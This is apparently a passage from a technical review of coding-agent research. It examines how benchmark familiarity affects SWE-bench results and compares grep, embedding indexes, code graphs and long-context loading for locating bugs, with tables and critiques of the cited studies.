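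GPT-5.1's starting score is surprisingly low, given that *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported 65% for the older GPT-5 on the same benchmark, also with mini-SWE-agent. Chen and colleagues may have run GPT-5.1 with little or no extended reasoning. If so, their results don't show how it would perform with its full reasoning enabled.

The next table shows the effect of each change on the resolve rate, in percentage points. Gemini was tested only with all four changes at once.

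| Change | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded issue | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| New names | −6.4 | −7.4 | −6.0 |
| Reordered definitions | −3.4 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten code | −2.2 | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| All four | −11.2 | −8.4 | −6.0 |

New names caused most of the drop in performance. For DeepSeek, they lowered performance as much on their own as all four changes together. Rewording the issue made little difference, so the models don't seem to rely on recognising its exact text.

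### Where the extra actions went

Over 80% of the extra actions were exploratory, meaning the agent moved around the repository, searched, read files, or ran small pieces of code to see how the program behaves. GPT-5.4-mini took 8.6 more actions per task on average, and about seven of them were exploratory, mostly reading files and searching. DeepSeek used almost a third of its extra actions to run code.

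One Django bug, `django__django-11999`, shows how this can happen. When a database field has a fixed list of choices, Django adds a method that returns the readable label for the current choice, such as `get_status_display()` for a field called `status`. According to the issue, Django overwrites a developer's own version of this method.

In the original repository, the agent listed the files and then searched for `get_.*_display` in `django/db/models/`. The search led it to the code that installs the method without checking whether the developer has already written one. The agent then checked one related file and diagnosed the bug.

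In the disguised repository, the same code was in `storage_engine/object_models/`, and the method's name followed the pattern `render_%s_label`. The agent listed the Python files, looked through the top-level folders and searched both the source and the tests before it found the right file. It then read the surrounding code, the tests and some configuration files, and set up a small reproduction of the bug. It submitted the same patch as before, but took 217 actions instead of 37.

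Familiarity saved this agent work because it already knew where to look and needed less evidence that it had found the right code. The case is extreme, since the average number of actions at most roughly doubled. The agent diagnosed the bug correctly but came close to the limit of 250 actions, so it would have failed if the search had been slightly longer. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the lost tasks failed because the agent reached the limit.

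### How much did the models remember?

Before disguising anything, the researchers tested what the models could recall. Human experts split each issue into pieces and ordered them from general to specific. A model first saw only the task's identifier and a few general pieces, with no code, patch or tests. After each round, the experts checked its answer for correct details it hadn't been given. They either revealed more of the issue or asked for more concrete details.

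Every model showed some recall on over 65% of tasks, but this figure probably includes good guesses, since models can sometimes name the right file for an issue they have never seen. Chen and colleagues didn't run their recall test on new issues, so we don't know how much of the figure comes from guessing. Recall of details from the patch or tests is harder to explain by guessing.

Gemini's 300 tasks came from this test. Its resolve rate fell by 14.4 points, the largest drop of the four, as we would expect if the models had been relying on memory. But Gemini didn't attempt the other 200 tasks, so the larger drop could be due to the model rather than the choice of tasks.

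### Unfamiliar names or misleading ones?

`LedgerSuite` replaces a familiar name with a misleading one, since a ledger is a record of accounts and has little to do with a database query. The drop in resolve rates could come from losing the familiar name or from being misled by the new one.

Misleading names alone can badly impair a model's understanding of code. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave models short pieces of code with the original names, with neutral placeholders such as `func0`, or with misleading names taken from unrelated code. The models had to choose which of two descriptions matched the code. The wrong one described the program that had supplied the misleading names.

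| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |

Three of the four models did as well, or almost as well, with meaningless placeholder names, but lost 20 to 25 points when the names were misleading. Memory of the original code can't explain that difference, because the placeholders hid the original names too. However, these models are old, and Chen and colleagues didn't choose their new names to suggest a particular wrong answer.

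Newer models have this problem too. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when turning deliberately scrambled code back into readable code.

Evidence from another study also supports Chen and colleagues' argument that changing the names in code stops models from recalling what they have memorised. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the output of short programs, then changed the inputs so that the correct outputs changed too. On programming-contest puzzles with their original names, Llama 4 Maverick gave the old output in nine cases, as though it had memorised the answer. It did so in five cases when the names were strings of similar-looking characters and in three when they were misleading. The numbers are small, but misreading the code would not by itself explain why the model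 gave the old answer.

Memorised knowledge can also hinder a model when names change. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had models update a program to a new version of Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data. Without access to any files, 32 of 36 attempts passed the same 53 of 79 tests. After the researchers renamed the library's functions and classes, 66 of 70 attempts passed the same 24 tests, even though the attempts came from seven model families.

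In a related experiment, the researchers changed only some of the names. With ten new names, the models used the correct name 18% of the time and mixed the old and new names 35% of the time. Their knowledge of the real library interfered with their use of the new names. An agent that partly recognises a disguised copy of Django could make similar mistakes. These would lower its score without showing that it had needed its memory to solve the original task.

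To separate these effects, researchers would have to repeat the SchrodingerRepo experiment with neutral names as well as misleading ones. But neutral names such as `func0` also remove information that would help a newcomer to the project.

### The control on newer issues

Chen and colleagues tested whether their disguise makes tasks harder for reasons other than lost familiarity. They gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the model's release. If the disguise removes only familiarity, it should have little effect on these tasks, which the model has never seen. GPT-5.4-mini resolved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise.

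This result is weaker than it looks, because 17.27% of 110 tasks is only 19. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about 24% fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional drop here would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The researchers also ran this control with only one small model.

The number of actions is more informative, since all 110 tasks contribute to it. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks (from 15.8 to 17.1). If confusion over the new names alone explained the results, the agent should have needed many more actions on the new tasks too. Chen and colleagues also report a larger increase in old, widely used projects, but they give no figures.

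Another possible explanation is that the new tasks were too hard for GPT-5.4-mini. It failed most of them anyway, and an agent may give up on such tasks after a similar number of steps whatever the names are. A model that can solve most of the new tasks would provide a better test. For now, the control supports the view that familiarity reduces searching, but it doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from memory.

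### Do agents that explore more depend less on memory?

DeepSeek-v4-Flash explored more than GPT-5.4-mini even before the disguise, taking 46 actions per task compared with 11. After the disguise, it lost 8% of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 24%. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents that explore more are better at making up for missing familiarity but have longer runs.

The same pattern appeared when the two models answered 144 SWE-QA questions about Conan, Reflex and Streamlink, three Python projects that aren't in SWE-bench. With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini took 18% more actions and its score fell from 70.4 to 65.7. DeepSeek took 43% more actions, but its score fell only from 73.0 to 72.4. New names again had the largest effect. But these projects are public, so the models may know them too, and the researchers ran no control on unfamiliar projects.

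Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite doesn't fit the pattern. It explored slightly more than DeepSeek without the disguise and nearly doubled its actions with it, yet it lost a quarter of its successes. The choice of tasks may account for some of this. DeepSeek was also the strongest of the four models, and a stronger model may make better use of what it reads.

Li and colleagues give another reason to doubt that exploring more is enough. They changed SWE-bench Verified repositories in ways that force agents to read more widely:

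- they routed imports through a chain of extra files;
- they renamed the file that needs fixing and put similar-looking decoys nearby;
- they moved fixed values out of the code into separate data files.

Across eight models, the average resolve rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, while the number of files that agents opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened about seven files per task and lost 16% of its successes, the smallest share of any model, while Qwen3-Coder-Next opened 27 and lost 38%. These changes would also slow down a human newcomer, so the drop doesn't measure familiarity, but it does show that an agent can read many files without finding what it needs.

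In the original repositories, agents often read very little. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved, and no more than three in 88%. Memory could explain this, but so could the small size of most fixes in Verified.

Mohammadi and colleagues tried to measure directly whether reading leads to success. For each edit on SWE-bench Verified, they identified the files connected to the edited file by imports and calculated how many of them the agent had recently read. Across 122 runs, this measure distinguished successful runs from failed ones no better than chance.

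They got a very different result on tasks built around invented values, which no model could have memorised and an agent could find only by reading the right file. Four tests depended on each of the eight values. When the researchers removed some of the values from the repository, the typical run failed exactly the tests that needed them.

This contrast fits the idea that memory replaces some of the reading on famous projects. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the contrast doesn't prove this, because imports may be a poor guide to which files matter for a real bug.

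### Training an agent on one project

Training a model on a codebase is another way to measure the value of familiarity. *SWE-smith* (2025) compares two copies of a small model with 7 billion parameters. One was trained on 700 tasks from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and the other on 700 tasks from 100 different projects. On later SymPy issues, the specialist resolved 21.2% and the generalist 13.6%. In a second comparison, extra training on SymPy raised a larger model's score from 33.3% to 42.4%. But the test had only 22 issues, so each gain amounts to about two more issues solved. The second comparison is also less fair because the SymPy-trained version had more training in total.

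Peng, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *SWE-Spot*, with a 4-billion-parameter model and seven projects. They trained the model further using only material from before the end of 2020, then tested it on later tasks, including 231 issues. The model learned from recorded sessions in which Gemini 2.5 Pro explored the projects, filled in missing functions, fixed old bugs reintroduced by the researchers, and wrote tests. The trained model beat open models up to eight times its size, although all of them could search the repositories.

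In early trials, the researchers trained the model only on a project's source files, which brought negligible gains. A small model seems to benefit more from practice at working in a codebase than from memorising it. *SWE-Spot* concentrates on small models on the grounds that large ones may gain less from such practice, because they are better at learning an unfamiliar project as they go.

### Knowing the fix but missing the place

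An agent may have seen the correct patch in training and still fail because it edits the wrong code. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard results.

Their program first tests whether a model has seen a project. It shows the model the beginning of a piece of code that recurs in the project and checks whether the model can supply a rare word that comes next. Every commercial model they analysed passed this test for every project in Verified. The program then counts the developers' fix as seen if it is still in the last version of the project before the model's training cutoff. On models with public training data, this method separated seen fixes from unseen ones well.

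Wu and colleagues then recalculated each model's resolve rate using only the tasks with unseen fixes. The table shows the best leaderboard entry for each model.

| Model | Released | All 500 tasks | Unseen fixes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | 63.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% |

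The gap is smaller for the newer models, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that those models rely less on memory. But the two sets of tasks aren't equally difficult. Most fixes in Verified are older than the newer models' training cutoffs, so a fix usually counts as unseen because developers later removed or rewrote it. Code that needs repeated changes may be harder to fix. The models may also have seen some of the "unseen" fixes in older copies of the project.

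All ten top leaderboard entries failed on the same 30 tasks with seen fixes. In 16 of these, the agents failed mainly because they looked in the wrong place. In another eight, they fixed only part of the bug, often because they hadn't found all the code that needed changing.

One of the 16 was `django__django-14792`, a bug in how Django handles time zones. The developers fixed it by changing one line of `_get_timezone_name`, in `django/utils/timezone.py`. The agent TRAE instead changed `_prepare_tzname_delta`, a function in Django's PostgreSQL code. That was a reasonable place to look, because the function swaps the plus and minus signs in time zone names, but it didn't contain the fault.

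Wu and colleagues explain such failures as memorised patches that the agent applied in the wrong place, but their evidence doesn't establish this. TRAE's patch rewrites the rules for swapping signs and looks nothing like the developers' one-line fix, so there is no sign that the model remembered that fix.

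## Is plain text search enough, or do agents need an index?

TRAE searched Django's code for the cause of the time zone bug and settled on the wrong function. A better search tool might have led it to the right one. grep is little help to an agent that can't guess the words in the code. Other tools search by meaning or follow the links between functions, but most of them need an index, a database that someone has to build in advance and update whenever the code changes. Developers of coding agents disagree about whether an index is worth the trouble.

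### One query, six ways to search

GitHub's command-line program has a command, `gh pr checks`, that shows the results of a pull request's automated checks. A user reported that the command prints nothing if the repository has no checks, and asked for a message explaining this. The relevant code is in `pkg/cmd/pr/checks/checks.go`, where the function `checksRun` stops without printing when the list of results is empty. Lasbordes and colleagues gave this issue to a small model, once with grep and once with their semantic search tool, colgrep.

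The model used grep to search for "no open pull requests", a phrase from the issue. It found `status.go`, which prints a similar message for a different command, and submitted that file as its answer. It also searched for "no CI checks" and found nothing, because the bug was that this message was missing. A stronger model might have listed the folders in `pkg/cmd/pr` and noticed one called `checks`.

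Keyword ranking scores every file against all the words in the query, so a file can do well without matching an exact phrase. The standard formula is BM25, which also chose the files for Claude 2 in the first SWE-bench tests:

score = sum over the query's words of [rarity × count × (k + 1) ÷ (count + k × (1 − b + b × length ÷ average length))]

rarity = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

Here, *count* is how often the word appears in the file, N is the number of files, and n is the number of files that contain the word. The settings k and b are typically about 1.2 and 0.75. Suppose a repository has 1,000 files, of which 40 contain "checks" and 400 contain "message". The rarity of "checks" is 3.2 and that of "message" is 0.9, so a match on "checks" adds much more to a file's score. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, so in a file of average length, ten occurrences score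 only about twice as much as one. BM25 would probably rank `checks.go` highly, but it cannot connect `StatusCheckRollup`, the code's name for the results, with CI.

An embedding index can make that connection. A model converts each piece of code into a vector (a list of numbers) in such a way that pieces with similar meanings have similar vectors. The search tool converts the query in the same way and returns the closest pieces. Many indexes store one vector for each piece of code, but colgrep stores one for each token and adds up the best matches:

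score = sum over the query's tokens of [highest similarity to any token in the piece of code]

The model tried two descriptions of the problem. colgrep ranked `checks.go` second for one and first for the other, and the model submitted the right file.

A code graph records which files import each other and which functions call each other. In this case, `NewCmdChecks`, which sets up the command, calls `checksRun`, so an agent that had found the first function could follow the link to the second. A language server, the program behind "go to definition" and "find all references" in code editors, can provide similar links on demand. Unlike grep, it can tell apart two functions with the same name. Both the graph and the language server need a starting point, such as a function name from the issue. A language server may also need the project's dependencies on disk to work out what a name refers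 to.

The last option is to skip the search. The harness could put the whole `pkg/cmd/pr` folder, or as much of the repository as fits, into the model's context window and have the model look for the fault there.

### What the companies report

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, has said that early versions used a local embedding index, but that the developers dropped it because agentic search generally worked better and avoided problems with security, privacy and out-of-date indexes. He gave no figures, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agentic search because it sells the tokens that repeated searching uses.

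Augment, another maker of coding agents, reached a similar conclusion about SWE-bench Verified. *Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE-Bench Agent (Lessons from Augment)*, published on jxnl.co, summarises an interview with Colin Flaherty, a former founding engineer at Augment. The team tried adding embedding-based tools but found that "grep and find were sufficient", which surprised Flaherty. The agent made up for its simple tools by trying different searches until it found what it needed. Augment's own product is built around a code index, so the company had no commercial reason to play down the value of one.

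Flaherty doesn't think grep is always enough. The repositories in SWE-bench are fairly small, and their code is full of distinctive words. Flaherty expects embeddings to become essential for large codebases, for text such as Slack messages, and for outside code that the model hasn't memorised. Grep may have been sufficient on SWE-bench partly because the models already knew the projects, since a model that remembers Django can guess what to search for. When Chen and colleagues gave Django and the other projects unfamiliar names, agents needed many more actions to find the same code.

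Cursor sells a code editor that indexes its users' projects. In November 2025, it reported that adding semantic search raised agents' accuracy on questions about codebases by 12.5% on average in its own test.

These positions overlap. Cursor's agent uses both grep and an index, and Flaherty recommends keeping an existing index as an extra tool for agents. The practical question is whether an index helps an agent that already has grep.

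### How well do indexes rank the right code?

Embedding models do very well on older tests of code search, where the query might describe a function and the answer is that function. A bug report is a harder query because it describes symptoms and may share few words with the code that needs changing.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-Bench*, measured the difference. They took 5,061 issues and pull request descriptions from SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, split each repository into pieces, and checked how highly each search method ranked the pieces that the developers had changed. There was no agent, so each method had one query and one ranked list. The main score, NDCG@10, rewards putting the right pieces near the top:

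DCG = sum over the first ten results of [(2^relevance − 1) ÷ log₂(position + 1)]

NDCG@10 = DCG ÷ the highest DCG possible × 100

If only one piece is relevant, ranking it first scores 100, ranking it third scores 50 and ranking it tenth scores 29.

| Method | Older code-search tasks | Finding the code to change | Relevant pieces in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 34.7 | 13.0 | 38.8% |
| bge-m3 | 23.8 | 4.6 | 18.3% |
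| CodeRankEmbed | 47.4 | 12.1 | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 71.7 | 20.3 | 48.0% |
| The same model, trained on pull requests | 63.0 | 32.8 | 66.4% |

(The first two columns of scores are NDCG@10, and the last column is for finding the code to change.)

An embedding index isn't always better than keyword matching. Two of the embedding models in the table did worse than BM25 at finding the code to change, including CodeRankEmbed, which was made for code. Qwen3-Embedding-8B beat BM25 by seven points, and SweRankEmbed-Large, a model trained to match issues with code, beat it by nine. Training Qwen3-Embedding-8B on 53,301 pull requests from other projects added 12.5 points to its score but made it worse at older code-search tasks. Four of the researchers also worked on the Qwen3 embedding models, but this doesn't explain why those models did so much worse on the new tasks than on the old ones.

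An index can also contain descriptions of the code instead of the code itself. In *Retrieval-Oriented Code Representations in Agentic Bug Localization*, Caumartin, Chen and Costa (2026) had a language model write a short summary of each file's role in the project, then searched the summaries. Compared with searching file paths, this raised the share of bugs with a correct file among the first five results by up to 40%. The summaries were 10 to 21 times smaller than the source code. When the researchers used them to rank files in Agentless, the share of tasks with a correct file in the top six rose by 4.7%, to 94%. But no single kind of text worked best with every search method, and a summary can become wrong when a developer edits the file.

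An agent needs to find more than the code it has to change. For one Django issue, Zhang and colleagues counted one piece of code that had to change and 58 that were useful for deciding how to change it safely. They tested whether such context matters by limiting which files an agent could read. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent resolved 62% of tasks when it could read only the files with code to change, 69% when it could also read the useful context, and 73% with no limits. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers other programming languages, the figures were 23.3%, 39.5% and 42.0%. The limits also interfered with running tests, so comparing the two limited versions with each other is fairer than comparing either with the unlimited one.

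### Following the links between files

A graph should help when the context an agent needs shares few words with the issue. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) compared keyword search, embeddings and RepoMap, which ranks files by their paths, the names in them and the references between them. RepoMap imitates the repository map in Aider, an open-source coding agent.

In the part of the benchmark closest to diagnosis, the query is the output of a failing test and the answer is the source file that caused the failure. There are 101 such tasks. The table shows the average share of the correct files in the first 20 results, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

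MRR = average over all tasks of [1 ÷ position of the first correct file]

| Method | Correct files in the top 20 | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| RepoMap | 83.7% | 0.274 |
| Keyword search with extra weight for paths and names | 69.6% | 0.208 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 79.7% | 0.165 |
| BM25 | 49.3% | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 50.5% | 0.083 |

A failing test's output usually names the test and some nearby functions, but often not the file at fault. Embedding models tended to return the test file, because its text is closest to the query. RepoMap could follow the references from the test to the code it uses.

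Embeddings did better in other parts of the benchmark, such as finding the tests that go with a change. Across all 345 tasks with a correct file, Qwen3-Embedding-8B found 70.3% of the files, RepoMap 63.3% and BM25 44.5%. RepoMap's figure depends heavily on a few projects, since four of the 25 supplied over half of the tasks. When Qin and Xie gave every project equal weight, RepoMap's figure fell to 46.2% and Qwen3-Embedding-8B's to 61.9%.

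Because the two methods find different files, combining them works better than using either alone. Qin and Xie merged their rankings with a simple formula:

combined score = sum over the methods of [1 ÷ (60 + position in that method's ranking)]

On the failing tests, the merged list contained 88.0% of the correct files.

These results are for single queries, so Qin and Xie also looked at what agents found through their own searches. On 287 tasks, the agents opened none of the needed files in 27% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. In 62.7% of tasks, both GPT-5.4 in Codex and the Qwen3-Embedding-8B index found a correct file. Only the index found one in 16.7%, and only the agent did in 10.1%. The comparison favours the index, because any correct file among its 20 results counted, while Codex typically looked at about six files.

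To see whether an index would help such an agent, Qin and Xie gave GPT-5.5 different files to start from on 45 tasks. The agent could then list folders, use grep and read files before submitting up to three. They scored its answer by F1, which combines precision (the share of submitted files that are correct) with recall (the share of correct files that it submitted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

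| Files provided at the start | F1 | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 3.7 |
| Random incorrect files | 0.34 | 8.5 |
| Results of keyword search | 0.40 | 6.2 |
| Results of Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.37 | 5.5 |
| Merged results of embeddings and RepoMap | 0.40 | 5.4 |
| The correct files | 0.63 | 4.2 |

Keyword search helped as much as the more complicated methods, though the agent attempted each task only once per row and differences of a few hundredths could easily be chance. The random files had a surprising effect. They more than doubled the number of tool calls and raised the share of tasks in which the agent came across a correct file from 51% to 73%. Some of the benefit of providing search results may therefore come simply from getting the agent to look around more. (This experiment counts whole files, although the relevant lines are usually a small part of a file, and it doesn't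 test whether the agent could fix anything.)

An index returns its closest matches even when the repository contains nothing relevant. Qin and Xie included 50 issues whose cause was outside the repository, such as in a dependency or a mistake by the user. Ignoring low-scoring results did more harm than good with all three search methods they tested, because it threw away too many useful results. When grep finds no matches, the result is at least clear, though it may only mean that the agent guessed the wrong word.

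### grep and semantic search in the same agent

Lasbordes and colleagues ran the most direct comparison for code. They built two versions of their file-finding agent, which does the same job as Cognition's commercial SWE-grep. One version had a read-only terminal with grep, and the other had the same terminal plus colgrep. They trained each version with its own tools, first on a larger model's recorded searches and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for submitting the right files.

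The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 issues in seven languages other than Python.

| Stage of training | grep | With colgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4 | 29.4 |
| After imitating the larger model | 32.8 | 44.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.2 | 54.0 |

colgrep was a great help to the untrained model, but its advantage shrank from 17 points to 4 as the model learned to search. Part of what the index offered was a substitute for skill at choosing search terms. When the researchers used only Python examples for the imitation stage, scores on the other languages fell by 14.9 points with grep and only 2.1 with colgrep, averaged over three small models. A grep pattern has to fit the language's syntax and naming habits, whereas a description in English works for any language.

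The results reverse when the agents have to identify the right functions. On the Python issues of SWE-bench Lite, the trained grep agent scored 25.1 on this task and the colgrep agent scored 9.5. Exact matching may be better for finding a particular function within a file, and the colgrep agent rarely used colgrep's option to filter results by exact text. An agent that goes on to repair the bug needs to find both the right file and the right function.

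Four of the five researchers work at LightOn, the company that makes colgrep. They also tested only models with fewer than two billion parameters. The shrinking gap suggests that a frontier model would gain less from colgrep, but they didn't measure this.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026), which people who argue for plain text search often cite, tested agents on 116 questions about past conversations, such as what a user had said and when, rather than on code. Grep beat an embedding index in all ten combinations of model and harness when the harness showed search results directly to the model. When the harness saved the results to a file for the agent to open, embeddings won in five of the ten. Sen and colleagues say that grep may have an advantage on these questions because the answers are often exact dates, numbers and phrases, and that results could differ for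 code.

The experiment has other problems too. In one harness, every run began with 15 results from the embedding index, even when the agent could then use only grep. Scores also vary a lot between the paper's two experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, using grep on the complete set of conversations, scored 76.7% in the first and 94.0% in the second. That difference is larger than most gaps between grep and embeddings, so the paper is weak evidence even about conversations.

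### Loading the code into the context window

If a model could read a whole repository at once, it would need neither grep nor an index. Large projects still don't fit in a model's context window, but a program could load the most relevant part.

In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave models about 64,000 tokens of code for each of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, including every file in the reference patch, and asked for a patch in one attempt. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B resolved 7% of the tasks and GPT-5-nano resolved none. As an agent with only a shell, GPT-5-nano resolved 31%, even though it had to find the files itself. Its runs usually stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens.

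The two setups differed in more than the amount of code the models saw, so the extra code may not explain the whole drop. The agent could run code, see errors and try again, while the other setup allowed only one attempt. Many of the failed patches had incorrect line numbers or named files that didn't exist, so they may have failed because of their format even if the model had understood the bug. Raju and colleagues didn't test single attempts with a short prompt, which would have shown how much of the drop came from length. Both models are also small by current standards.

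Unneeded code can do harm even when its format isn't a problem. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes a SymPy bug in which comparing the number zero with a Boolean constant gave inconsistent results. The model wrote a small, correct patch when given only the faulty file, but attempted a speculative redesign when given more code. In other cases, the extra code helped because the model couldn't understand or write the fix without it. Someone or something therefore still has to choose which code to load, based on what the fix depends on.

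### Nine Kubernetes bugs

Kubernetes is a system for running software across many machines, and its codebase has millions of lines, far more than most projects in SWE-bench. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, or CNCF, which oversees Kubernetes, published an experiment in May 2026 that compared an index with a clone on real bugs from the project. An engineer chose nine open pull requests and gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of each issue. The agent had five minutes to write a patch, in each of three setups:

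- **Index only.** The agent could query an index that combined BM25 with embeddings, and saw only the pieces of code that it returned.
- **Index and clone.** The agent had to query the index first, then could read files in a full clone.
- **Clone only.** The agent searched the clone with ordinary commands such as grep and find.

The engineer had to make the index compulsory in the second setup because, in early trials, the agent skipped it whenever the issue mentioned a file name.

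| Average per bug | Index only | Index and clone | Clone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 min 16 s | 2 min 25 s | 2 min 24 s |
| Calls to the model | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| New tokens read | 44,000 | 27,000 | 23,000 |
| Tokens written | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Earlier tokens sent again | 141,000 | 234,000 | 162,000 |
| Total tokens | 187,000 | 264,000 | 189,000 |

The index-only agent was the fastest because it didn't open files or explore folders. It read the most new text but made the fewest calls, so it used almost the same number of tokens as the clone-only agent. The agent with both tools used about 40% more tokens than either, mostly because each call to the model sends the whole conversation again. The clone-only agent's time varied the most, from 41 seconds to the full five minutes, depending on how clearly the issue pointed to the code.

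The engineer compared each patch with the one in the pull request and graded whether it changed the right files, changed the right place in them, respected the system's design, dealt with tests, and was complete. On two bugs whose descriptions named the file, the function and the expected behaviour, every setup scored well and the clone-only agent was slightly ahead. On another bug, which concerned records of downloaded software images, the compulsory index search led the agent to code that checks policies, which helped it design a better fix.

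The most common failure was an incomplete fix, and it happened in every setup. In a bug about network connections on Windows, all three agents fixed the main fault but missed necessary changes in a related file, `proxier.go`. In another bug, two processes could try to create the same storage location at once, which caused an error. The developers' fix passed the error on to the function's caller and changed the caller to tolerate it. All three agents instead suppressed the error where it occurred. The two agents with a clone also noticed that the codebase already contained part of a fix, and stopped there. In a third bug, the index-only agent corrected one piece of sorting code but not another with the same fault.

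A search tool can't fix this by itself, because the agents stopped searching once the immediate problem seemed to be solved. A language server's "Find all references" command would list a function's callers, but an agent would still have to run it. The experiment didn't include a language server or a call graph.

Nine bugs are too few to show which setup is best. Even if one setup had beaten another on seven of the nine, two equally good setups would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The agent also attempted each bug only once per setup. The pull requests were still open, so the developers may have later changed the patches used as the answers. The article concludes that workflow matters more than the choice of model, which an experiment with one model can't establish. The index software, KAITO, is also a CNCF project. The finding about incomplete fixes is more convincing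 because it describes specific mistakes that readers can check against the pull requests.

### When is an index worth having?

The size of the codebase makes a modest difference. In live use, Cursor found that semantic search increased the share of the agent's code that users kept by 0.3%, and by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files. Ranking also becomes harder as a repository grows, because more pieces of code resemble the right one. Among the *CORE-Bench* issues with relatively few relevant pieces, Qwen3-Embedding-8B's first 100 results included 55.9% of the relevant code in small repositories and 48.2% in large ones. Both grep and an index are therefore less reliable in a large project, and the Kubernetes experiment found no clear advantage for either.

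The wording of the issue probably matters more. Many benchmark issues include an error message or function name that an agent can search for with grep. Zhang and colleagues removed 68 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from their test because the text gave away the answer, in one case by naming the exact lines to change. Users of coding agents often give less detail. When the researchers rewrote the issues as short requests to an assistant, Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score for finding the code to change fell from 20.3 to 17.2, so embeddings benefit from specific details too. An index is most useful when the user describes a symptom in everyday words and the code uses different ones. If the user has the output of a failing test, a tool that follows references is a better choice.

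A strong model can make up for simple tools by trying several searches, as Augment's team saw. A small model can't do this as well, and the large gains in Lasbordes and colleagues' experiment came before the small model had learned how. A strong model may have the same difficulty on a private codebase, where it has no memory of the names to search for. None of these experiments tested that case.

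An index describes the code as it was at the last update. If a developer renames a function or the agent edits a file, the index can return code that no longer exists, while grep reads the files currently on disk. A tool can update an index without rebuilding all of it. Across the snapshots that Qin and Xie used for three of their tasks, 82% of the pieces of code were exact duplicates of others, so a tool can reuse most of its vectors and convert only the pieces that have changed. If the index can't keep up with the edits, the agent should use it only to choose which files to open, and read the code from the clone.

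## Why do agents that search still misdiagnose bugs?

An agent can have a good search tool and an up-to-date clone and still misdiagnose a bug. It may search for the wrong words, open the right file but read the wrong part, or read the faulty code without recognising the fault. It may settle on the first explanation that seems to fit. Some bugs are visible only when the program runs. All of these failures can lead to a patch that fails its tests, so researchers can't distinguish them by resolve rate. Several studies from 2026 therefore measured the steps before the patch.

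### Searching for the wrong words

A scikit-learn user reported that `fowlkes_mallows_score`, a function that measures how well two groupings of the same data agree, gave a warning when its variables got too big. The function's last line multiplies two 32-bit integers, and the product can be too large to store. In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this issue to 12 search systems and asked each for up to five sections of code.

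Three of the systems searched only once, using the text of the issue as the query. Two of them missed the right file and returned mostly general pages, such as the project's issue template and contributor guide. The third, BM25, found the function but ranked it fifth, below similar pages. These searches went wrong because the query contained many words that are more common in the project's documentation than in its code. The paper instead attributes the results to the lack of a rare name in the issue, but the issue's title contains the function's name, and searching for `def fowlkes_mallows_score` with grep would lead straight to it. The other nine systems, including Claude Code and Codex, all found the right file.

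An agent can pick useful search terms from an issue only if the issue contains some. In the `gh pr checks` example, the small model searched for a message that the program had never printed. Unfamiliar names also make it harder to guess what to search for, which may be why Chen and colleagues saw agents spend most of their extra actions exploring the disguised repositories. In the 1,663 tasks of *Active-SWE* (2026), agents must find bugs without an issue report, so they have no words to start from.

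### The right file but the wrong lines

According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, general coding agents find just 14–19% of the important lines. The figure matches the *SWE-Explore* paper, but "important lines" here doesn't mean the lines that have to change.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used 848 issues from 203 projects. Strong models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had solved each issue at least twice. For each issue, the researchers kept the lines that every successful run had read. If one run read lines 40–80 of a file and another read lines 60–100, they kept lines 60–80. A language model then suggested adding sections that only some runs had read but that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

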